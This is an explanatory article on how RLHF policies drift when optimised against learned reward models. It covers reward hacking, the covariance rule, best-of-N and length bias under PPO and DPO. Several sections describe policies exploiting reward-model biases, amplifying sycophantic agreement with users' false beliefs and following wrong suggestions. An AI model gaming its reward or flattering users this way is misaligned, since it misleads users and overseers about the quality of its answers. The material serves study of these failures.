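# Where RLHF Policies Drift When Optimised Against Learned Reward Models

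## How does RLHF move a model away from where it started?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF, which largely affects the style of a model's answers, is now one of several stages of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it beside supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions at all, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

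Lambert illustrates the change with a question about sleeping better. An early model replies in one sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The richer answer has a title, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits and a closing rule of thumb. Drift means any change that optimising the reward causes in how often a model's answers show some feature, such as lists or caveats. Developers want some of this drift but not all of it. There are two common explanations of the unwanted part, and understanding how they differ requires knowing what happens at each step of training.

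### From comparisons to a score

The process begins with a model that can only continue text. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for the model to imitate (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). This supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts and produced the base model, also called the reference model. Drift is movement away from this model. The model in training is the policy, a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt.

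Next, Ouyang and colleagues collected preference data by asking labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. They did this for 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from supervised models and a minority from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparisons mostly cover the kind of text the base model writes.

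*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In response to a prompt about who the South African president is, one answer reads, in full, "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advises checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which is more accurate but also longer and includes a caveat. The label records only which answer won.

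A reward model turns such labels into numbers. It is usually a language model whose output layer has given way to one that produces a single score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A 2-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

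Suppose the trained reward model gives a score of 0 to the Zuma answer and 2 to the Ramaphosa answer with its caveat. This pair doesn't determine the score for a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa". If the difference is entirely due to accuracy, the bare name should also get 2. Other pairs in the data will narrow the possibilities, but if their accurate answers also tend to be careful and long, the reward model will partly reward care and length. Suppose it gives the bare name 1.

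### From a score to a change in behaviour

In the last step, the policy answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The classic algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains another network to predict each answer's score, pushes the policy towards answers that score higher than predicted, and limits the size of each update.

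Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adopted, does without the additional network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers to the South African question are bare names scoring 1 and the other two have caveats and score 2, the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the bare names get −1 and the answers with caveats get +1. These values would be the same if the caveat added only a tenth of a point. A slight but consistent preference in the reward model can therefore influence the policy as much as a strong one when nothing else separates the answers. Because the same parameters produce the answers to every other prompt, caveats may become more likely there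 too.

Left alone, this process would keep going. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the base model's. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the base model's probability. The policy then maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence

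where β is the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pursues the reward. (Many papers write β for the reciprocal, so that a large β means a strong penalty.) In the ideal solution each base-model answer gets a weight of exp(β × reward). If the base model adds the caveat half the time, a 1-point lead at β = 1 raises that share to 73%, and at β = 3 to 95%.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to what the reward model saw in training. Later work repeats the second reason, and according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used some form of the penalty in 2026. The second reason treats unfamiliar text as the danger, but both answers in the example are familiar. Raising the share of answers with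 the caveat from 50% to 73% gives a KL divergence of only 0.11, and always adding the caveat gives 0.69. The penalty is mild when a common habit becomes universal, but large when the policy shifts to answers the base model almost never writes.

Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model without further training. The base model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. If half of the base model's answers contain a caveat and the reward model always scores those answers higher, best-of-2 returns a caveat 75% of the time and best-of-4 returns one 94% of the time. Increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning can lead to over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward, the quality it is supposed to estimate, stalls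 or falls.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the ideal policy so that the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the base model's serves as the answer's score. Training then fits these ratios to the labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

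### Two explanations of unwanted drift

On the first explanation, optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of answer that the preference data rarely or never compare. The reward model still scores these answers, but with little or no preference data behind the scores. Some of the scores will be too high, and optimisation will favour the answers that receive them. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that the reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the resulting gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers.

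*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A base model produces three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward combines acceptability with a spurious component that favours the third answer enough to give it the highest score. The reward looks sound on ordinary samples because it ranks the first answer above the second and the third rarely appears. Strong optimisation, however, shifts probability onto the third. For the third answer to become as common as the first, β times its lead in score over the first must reach about 3.2, the logarithm of 49/2, whereas a value of 1 was enough for a large change in the caveat example.

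The second explanation is that the reward model has a systematic bias, an error in one consistent direction that it makes even on kinds of answer its data cover well. The relevant measure is the reward gap, which is the average score of answers with a feature minus the average score of answers without it. If caveats add nothing of value but answers with them score 1 point higher on average, the reward model is biased towards caveats. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, develop this explanation for agreement with users' false beliefs. In their analysis, optimisation amplifies a bias that the reward already has, and they trace that bias to the people who labelled the data.

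A bias in the reward does not guarantee drift. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an AI judge to supply the reward and planted one bias in it at a time, such as a preference for self-praise or for a certain tone. In two of eight combinations of bias and dataset, the policy never exploited the bias. The researchers guess that the favoured behaviour was too rare in those datasets to turn up during training. If so, the second explanation works best for features the base model already shows fairly often, which seem to include length, lists and caveats.

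### Telling them apart

Both explanations predict reward hacking, in which the policy increases the learned reward in ways that do not improve the true reward, but their other predictions differ.

| Test | Data-sparse region | Systematic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimisation pressure | Little drift until the policy has moved far | Drift from the start, in the direction of the reward gap |
| Several reward models, trained independently on the same data | Their scores for the drifted answers disagree | They agree on the wrong score |
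| More comparisons of the same kind | The error shrinks as coverage improves | The error remains |
| Human raters | They turn the drifted answers down when they see them | They often favour the same feature |

Testing under weak optimisation pressure probably gives the clearest evidence of what causes drift. A policy that has barely moved from the base model still writes similar answers, so drift at that stage is very unlikely to come from unusual text. Drift that appears only under strong pressure is harder to interpret, because it might come from text unlike most of the reward model's training data, or from a feature the reward model is biased towards that was rare at first and took time to spread.

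The second test relies on idiosyncratic errors, which one reward model makes but another trained on the same data does not. Plentiful comparisons pull all the models towards similar scores, but the scores can scatter where comparisons are missing. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest tracking disagreement among several reward models as a warning of over-optimisation, and Liu and colleagues describe averaging the models' scores as a remedy. Neither method helps against an error that all the models share. Reward models built on the same pretrained model may also extrapolate in similar ways to text that none of them has seen, so their agreement is less conclusive than it looks.

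More data is the hardest of the four to interpret because its effect depends on which data is added. Extra comparisons of base-model answers fill in rare kinds of answer only slowly. Labels on the policy's newest answers fill them in directly, but can still carry the raters' bias. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining on fresh feedback slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. The slowing could be evidence that data was scarce. The shrinking gains could reflect the remaining bias, but they are poor evidence of it on their own. *DeepSeekMath* also saw most of the improvement in the first round when it retrained its reward model on new samples from the policy, even though its labels came from checking whether mathematical answers were correct, which leaves little room for a rater's taste.

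Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models had learned was therefore common to the labellers, but this result cannot show how much of it was good judgement and how much was a shared weakness. Casper and colleagues note that raters' mistakes can be correlated, for instance when a task's constraints lead many of them to prefer evasive answers. If human votes are used as the true reward, the test will miss any error that the voters share. Some systematic biases do not begin with raters. For example, a reward model can credit length just because accurate answers in its data were longer, even if nobody cared about length.

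The two explanations can also operate in sequence. If a reward model is biased towards longer answers and no answer in its preference data exceeds 400 words, the bias can first lengthen the policy's answers from 150 words to 400, which the data covers, and then to 600, where the reward model is extrapolating. Collecting new labels during training may not prevent this. Casper and colleagues warn that overvalued features become steadily more common in the feedback data while undervalued ones disappear, until the policy no longer produces the alternatives that would expose the mistake. Lambert calls it an open research question which kinds of training error produce the familiar symptoms of over-optimisation, such as hedging and sycophancy.

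## What decides the direction of the drift?

If biased scores cause the drift, the policy should move in the direction of the reward gap from the start. Shapira and colleagues work out when this holds. Their proof applies to the ideal policy, which maximises the KL-penalised reward exactly, without the practical limits of the network or training budget.

### The covariance rule

Take one prompt. Write π₀(y) for the base model's probability of answer y, π(y) for the policy's probability and r(y) for the score. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) puts this condition into a few lines of algebra, which require

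r(y) − (1/β) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

to be equal for all answers. Solving for π(y) gives the ideal policy:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer the base model never gives keeps a probability of zero.

Now pick a feature, and let g(y) be 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest. Write w for the weight exp(β × r). The feature's share under the ideal policy is the base model's average of g × w, divided by Z. Subtracting the share it had under the base model leaves

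change in share = Cov(g, w) / Z

where Cov, the covariance, is the average of g × w minus the average of g times the average of w. Z is always positive, so a feature becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight among the base model's answers. The same formula works for quantities such as word count.

A feature can become more common without causing the higher score, as long as it tends to appear in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) point out in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that evolutionary biologists have known this rule since 1970 as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait. They simulated GRPO on 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each and rewarded only the quality of the answer. A trait with no effect on the reward spread when it was more common among good answers and declined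 when it was more common among poor ones.

The covariance is calculated across answers to the same prompt. If answers to medical questions have both more caveats and higher scores than answers to other questions, that alone does not push the policy to add caveats.

### Weak pressure and best-of-N

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the rule takes a simpler form. Let p be the feature's share of base-model answers, m₁ the average weight of answers with it and m₀ the average weight of answers without it. Then

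change in share = p(1−p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p(1−p) is largest when the base model shows the feature half the time and is zero when it shows the feature always or never. Shapira and colleagues conclude from this that optimisation can amplify agreement with users very little when the base model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

When β is small, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the formula becomes

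change in share ≈ β × p(1−p) × reward gap

Across many prompts, the direction of drift under weak pressure depends on the average of p(1−p) × reward gap, which can differ in sign from the average reward gap. Suppose that on half of the prompts the base model writes a list 50% of the time (p = 0.5) and lists lower the score by 0.2, while on the other half it writes a list 2% of the time (p = 0.02) and lists raise the score by 1. The average gap is +0.4, yet weak pressure makes lists rarer overall, because the base model writes nearly all its lists on the prompts where they lower the score.

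Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U(y) be the share of base-model answers that score no higher than y. A sample wins if the other N − 1 samples all score no higher, which has probability U^(N−1), and any of the N samples can be the winner. Each answer therefore gets a weight of N × U^(N−1), and

change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This is exact apart from ties, because best-of-N involves no training that could fall short of the optimum. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same weight and compares it with the exponential one. The two match only if β × reward equals (N−1) × log U plus a constant, so in general best-of-N and reinforcement learning produce different policies from the same scores.

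Best-of-N and reinforcement learning can push a feature in opposite directions, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If a share p of answers has the feature, best-of-2 changes that share by p(1−p) × (2q − 1), where q is the probability that a random answer with the feature outscores a random answer without it. For example, if nine in ten answers with a list score 1 point more than plain answers, and the tenth scores 20 points less because its formatting is broken, the average reward gap is −1.1. Weak reinforcement learning therefore makes lists rarer, but best-of-2 makes them more common, because an answer with a list beats a plain one 90% of the time.

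### Why base rates matter

The effect of base rates is clearest when every answer with the feature scores exactly 1 point more than every answer without it. The ideal policy then multiplies the feature's odds by exp(β).

| Share in the base model | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 5 | Lead needed for a 50% share at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% | 1.4 points |
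| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 13% | 6.9 points |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 13.8 points |

At β = 2, the feature that began at 20% appears in most answers, while the one that began at 0.1% still appears in fewer than one in a hundred, even though its share has grown about sevenfold and the common feature's only about threefold. Under very weak pressure, the rare feature would need a reward gap about 160 times as large to gain as many percentage points as the common one.

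With a lead of 13.8 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, the reward model predicts that people will choose the favoured answer about a million times as often as the other. Weak pressure therefore mostly amplifies what the base model already does, and only a very large scoring error can make a very rare kind of answer common.

Best-of-N has a stricter limit, because U is at most 1 and so no answer's weight can exceed N. Even if every answer with the feature beat every answer without it, best-of-16 would raise the feature's share from 0.1% to only 1.6%. A feature found in one in a million answers would need about 690,000 samples to have an even chance of appearing. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the total shift from the base model, measured by KL divergence, is at most log N − (N−1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16.

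These base rates are for kinds of answer. Almost any particular paragraph has a probability far below one in a million, but a great many paragraphs may end with a summary.

A policy can also reach rare text without any single large error. Suppose ten features occur independently, each in 20% of base-model answers, and each adds 1 point to the score. An answer with all ten has a base rate of about one in ten million. At β = 2, each feature appears in 65% of answers, and about 1.3% of answers have all ten. Their large lead in score is the sum of ten modest ones. Biases towards features that the preference data cover well can therefore lead a policy to combinations that never appear in the data's comparisons.

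### How a few extreme scores can reverse the drift

The sign of the reward gap determines the direction of drift only under weak optimisation pressure. As β grows, exp(β × r) depends more and more on the highest scores, so a few high-scoring answers can outweigh the average. Shapira and colleagues prove this by construction. In a numerical version of their construction, 20% of base-model answers contain a caveat, and all of these score 1. Of the answers without a caveat, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5, so the reward gap is 0.95 in favour of caveats.

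The share of answers with caveats first rises as expected, to about 28% at β = 0.65, then falls to 22% at β = 1 and below 1% at β = 2. At β = 2, nearly 99% of the policy's answers score 5, compared with 0.8% of the base model's. Each small increase in β changes the share of answers with caveats in proportion to the covariance between caveats and reward under the current policy. The share rises and then falls because this covariance goes from positive to negative as β increases.

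Whether the reversal is harmful depends on why those answers score 5. They might be excellent, or the reward model might overrate them because it had little training data like them. In the second case, a bias towards caveats caused the drift under weak optimisation pressure, and missing data caused the reversal. Errors large enough to do this are more common when the reward model's error distribution has a heavier tail.

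### How closely real training follows the rule

A policy in training has to find high-scoring answers by sampling them, and its developers stop training at some point, but the direction of the drift still seems to follow the covariance closely. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered how much a reward model favoured four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. They made eight altered versions and a control, then ran six partly trained policies through 200 more steps of training against each of the nine, for 54 runs in all. Before the runs, they used samples from the starting policies to compute each feature's covariance with the change in reward.

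In two of the eight versions, answers grew until many hit the length limit, so the researchers excluded both from the main analysis under a rule they had set beforehand. For the other six, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which the forecasts for the six starting policies agreed. It also explained 82% of the changes in headers and bold text, list markers and length.

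An alternative forecast used how much deleting only the feature lowers an answer's score, which is closer to the feature's own effect on the reward. It explained only 50%, and most of the difference came from length, where it explained 7% against 84% for the covariance. Longer answers tended to contain the headers whose reward had risen, so length could rise with them. Deletion tests can therefore miss a lot of drift, though these results come from a single 1.7-billion-parameter policy and mostly from one family of reward models.

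The size of the drift fits the ideal policy less well. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that raising the training objective is the same as reducing the KL divergence between the policy and the ideal one. The ideal policy is therefore the target of training, but training may stop well short of it. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the KL penalty corresponded to β = 200, with rewards measured in standard deviations, but after 200 steps the policies had moved only as far as a β between 41 and 49 would predict.

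A further experiment raised the reward for headers, bold text and list markers and varied the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty's strength made no clear difference to how fast formatting spread at first. By the end of training, a penalty four times weaker had increased the extra formatting from 3.9 to 7.4 elements per answer, whereas the ideal policy would have roughly quadrupled it. Early in a run, then, the learning rate and the number of steps determine the optimisation pressure, and the KL penalty matters later.

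A β of 200 also makes small reward errors matter. For the ideal policy, a lead of only 0.07 standard deviations would bring a one-in-a-million answer to even odds. If real policies rarely get there, it is probably because they never sample such answers. Each 200-step run in the main experiment produced 102,400 answers, so a kind of answer with a base rate of one in a million would turn up in about one run in ten, unless something else made it more common first. Simulations of the ideal policy can also miss rare answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the ideal policy without training by reweighting 8,192 base-model answers per prompt, a pool that will usually contain nothing much rarer than one in 8,192.

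Step-by-step training can also move away from the ideal policy for a long time. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses REINFORCE, the simple algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build. It constructs a single-prompt case in which the base model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time. During training, the average reward rises steadily while the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. In this setting, the update to each answer is proportional to both its current probability and its advantage in score, so a common, good answer can gain probability faster than a rarer, better one. Neither exact gradients nor a KL penalty towards the base model prevents the collapse. This is a worst case built for a proof, but it shows that a feature of the highest-scoring answers can become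 rarer for much of a run even though the ideal policy would make it more common.

The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, the ideal policy would follow it less often than the base model does, because following it earns no reward. But when suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time in training, two of three runs at each level produced models that followed almost every wrong suggestion on test questions. At 50%, one of three runs did. The models could have learned the arithmetic, since a control model trained without suggestions answered 99% of the same questions correctly when no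 suggestion was given. Following suggestions earned reward on most of the training prompts, and the models also did it on prompts where it reduced reward. For the same reason, a low base rate on one kind of prompt offers limited protection if the feature is common and well rewarded on others.

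## Why do answers get longer?

Length is the easiest kind of drift to measure. Researchers had known since at least 2020 that RLHF lengthens answers, but they mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the added length to the reward model instead.

### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train language models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data. For WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. For Stack, upvotes on the Stack Exchange forums decided which of two technical answers counted as better. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, and the answer whose prompt asked for something worse, such as an unhelpful reply, counted as the worse one. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or word fragments.

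| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in the preference data | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Average length from the base model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| How often the longer answer won in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
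| The same correlation after balancing the data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared the base model's scores with the trained policy's inside each band. Answers in the same band are about equally long, so a rise in score within a band must come mostly from something other than length. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so almost all of the gain came from more answers landing in the longer, higher-scoring bands.

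The 2% is rough because the trained policy's answers had become so long that few base-model answers fell in the same length bands. A KL penalty three times as strong kept the lengths closer together, and the share rose to 15%. The 53% on Stack probably understates the effect of length. The base model's answers there already averaged 203 tokens and the experiment cut answers off at 256, so the policy could gain little by writing more.

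Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length-only reward peaks at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the base model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. By this measure, the learned reward models did almost no better than a reward based only on length.

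But length alone did not determine the judges' preferences. When the researchers sampled eight base-model answers and kept the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained policy. Training for length must have changed the content as well. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is responsible, because repetitive padding is improbable under the base model, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by describing more. Without the penalty, the length-trained policies wrote longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons.

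### From a slight preference to a strong correlation

A 55.7% win rate for the longer answer is a weak preference, equivalent to a lead of only 0.23 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. Yet among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, score and length had an average correlation of 0.72, so length accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

These figures are compatible because a correlation measures how closely scores follow length, not how much they rise with it. A reward model that gave a tiny bonus for each extra token and had learned nothing else would have a correlation of 1. The WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length. It predicted 61.5% of the choices in held-out data, not much better than always picking the longer answer. Optimisation favours whatever makes some answers score higher than others, which here was mostly length.

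Singhal and colleagues followed each training pair over several passes through the data and recorded how much higher the reward model scored the preferred answer than the other. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. In most of the "easy" pairs, where the model became confident and was right, the preferred answer was the longer one. The pairs it got confidently wrong were usually those in which the shorter answer had won. The researchers conclude that reward models may rely too heavily on a small set of easy, length-biased examples.

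The pattern shows that the reward model relied on length, but it doesn't prove that the easy pairs caused this, because any model that relies on length will be most confident where length happens to predict the preferred answer. The easy pairs are at most part of the cause, since a reward model trained only on low-confidence pairs still had a correlation between reward and length of 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD, though it fell to 0.31 on Stack.

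The most direct remedy was to balance the data by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. This worked well on Stack. The correlation with length disappeared, the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the base model's, and AI judges preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model learned almost nothing else from the votes, and its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance.

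On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, and answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens. Singhal and colleagues say only that this bias may be harder to remove. This is probably because balancing equalises length between preferred and rejected answers in the data, while drift depends on how score and length vary together among the policy's own answers. RLCD's rejected answers came from prompts asking for worse replies, so a reward model could learn to favour willingness to explain even from pairs of equal length. If the policy's more forthcoming answers also tend to be longer, rewarding them will increase length too.

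The researchers trained a fourth reward model on judgements of harmlessness. Short refusals are often the safest answers, and this model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO did not lengthen answers when it optimised these scores, so it does not automatically produce longer answers.

### Did the policies leave the range of the data?

On WebGPT, the base model's answers were shorter than those in the preference data, so the policy at first moved towards lengths the data covered better. The experiment cut off every answer at 156 tokens during training, so the reward model never scored one longer than the data's average of 169. The policy learned not to stop early, and when the limit was raised to 256 for testing, it kept writing and averaged 230 tokens. That average therefore doesn't show that the reward model overrated unusually long answers.

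Answers cut off mid-sentence at token 156 were a familiar length, but the human comparisons probably included few that ended that way, so the reward model could have scored some of them wrongly.

On Stack, the policy's answers averaged 257 tokens with a limit of 256, so nearly every answer reached the limit, but that average is still close to the data's 236. RLCD is less clear because the policy's average of 94 tokens is about twice the data's, but the base model also started above the data's average, and an average alone does not show how rare 94-token answers were in the data.

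The result is clearer under weak optimisation pressure. With the stronger KL penalty, WebGPT answers grew only from 100 to 120 tokens, well within the range of the data, and length still accounted for 85% of the reward gain. The bias towards length was also visible before any reinforcement learning. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers from a base model with a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data and found that scores rose strongly with length.

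More data of the same kind would probably not have helped because, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), it would contain the same correlation. Singhal and colleagues also tried a bigger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, but it was only marginally more accurate. For PPO, then, the evidence on length mostly supports systematic bias.

### Why DPO lengthens answers too

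When Singhal and colleagues used DPO on the same three datasets, average lengths rose to 164, 248 and 68 tokens, somewhat less than under PPO. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that answers from Tülu 2, a family of open models, were 39% to 45% longer after DPO.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, saw answers roughly double in length on two datasets where the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in summaries of Reddit posts. Doubling puts the average summary nearly three standard deviations above the average preferred summary. Dialogue answers vary much more in length, so doubling raises their average by only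 about one standard deviation.

Park and colleagues attribute the growth in length to unfamiliar text. DPO's implicit reward, which is proportional to the logarithm of its probability ratio, had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset. On answers that the policy wrote itself, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward, so the length bias seemed to appear only outside the training data.

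However, part of this contrast is arithmetic. The logarithm for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens. The policy tends to write tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the base model does, so each token in its answers adds something to the sum on average. If the average is 0.05 per token, a 100-token answer scores 5 and a 200-token answer scores 10, whatever they contain. Any policy that has moved away from the base model will therefore show some correlation between length and score on its own answers, but not necessarily on answers written by someone else. This makes the result weaker evidence for the data-sparse explanation than it first appears.

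The timing also suggests that unfamiliar text did not start the growth. On the dialogues, answers had nearly doubled in length by the time the policy had trained on a tenth of the data. Moving further from the base model does not by itself lengthen answers either. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, some of the resulting policies had a larger KL divergence from the base model than some unpenalised policies but wrote answers of the same average length.

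Another possible cause is DPO's own training formula. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that the optimisation is sensitive to length, and its corrected version of the algorithm produced answers 10% to 40% shorter. Some developers now use a length-normalised variant of DPO, which *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used to tune six open models. If the formula itself makes answers longer, DPO can amplify a small length difference in the data even if the data have no gap in coverage, and then move the policy towards lengths that the data rarely contain.

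### When length carries information

Calling all of this growth a bias assumes that the extra words are useless. Singhal and colleagues give examples for and against that assumption. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the base model replied in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the policy added discomfort, safety concerns, personal choice and medical conditions, much of it speculation. Asked which mixture a magnet would separate, the base model chose paper and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then discussed every other option.

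Hu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its content. They divide the quality of an answer into desirability, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information it contains. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. Copying an answer three times makes it longer without adding information, and GPT-4 as judge preferred the original. It also rejected answers full of broad, unrelated detail. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 for thorough answers, these beat its ordinary ones 66% of the time, while concise answers beat the ordinary ones only 16% of the time. With human raters, the figures were 62% and 11%.

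Entropy is a crude measure, since a surprising sentence may not be useful. Still, the human votes show that a reward model with no preference for longer answers would misrepresent these raters' choices. Hu and colleagues also compared the Tülu 2 models with reference answers of similar length, and between two thirds and five sixths of the gain in win rate from DPO remained. This suggests a real improvement with some inflation from length, although the two sets of win rates are only roughly comparable because the reference answers differ.

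Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that votes alone cannot show how much any feature of an answer, such as length, is really worth. Suppose long answers are truly better by 0.5 points and raters are unbiased. The votes would look the same if length were worth nothing and every rater overvalued long answers by 0.5 points, however many votes were collected. Differences between raters can be estimated, but a bias they all share cannot be distinguished from quality. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the votes to determine how long answers should be, or they have to decide for themselves.

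### The shape of the bias

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that reward rose with length only up to a point. They trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogues, where the longer answer won 58% of test pairs, and then trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

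The scores that Hu and colleagues collected from ten widely used reward models are consistent with this. All ten scored GPT-4's detailed answers above its ordinary ones and its ordinary answers above its concise ones. In nine of the ten, going from concise to ordinary raised the score more than going from ordinary to detailed. This is only loose support, because the two changes may not have added the same number of tokens.

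Because the curve flattens, the pull towards length should weaken as answers grow. This also makes a fixed penalty per token a poor correction, because a penalty strong enough for short answers will be too strong for long ones. Zhao and colleagues instead continued to train the reward model on the preference data while reducing its correlation with their fitted curve, which they refitted at regular intervals.

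For the version built on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 81% to 74% on pairs where the longer answer had won and rose from 57% to 66% on pairs where the shorter answer had won. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the loss on one kind of pair offset the gain on the other, which explains how a length bias can survive ordinary testing.

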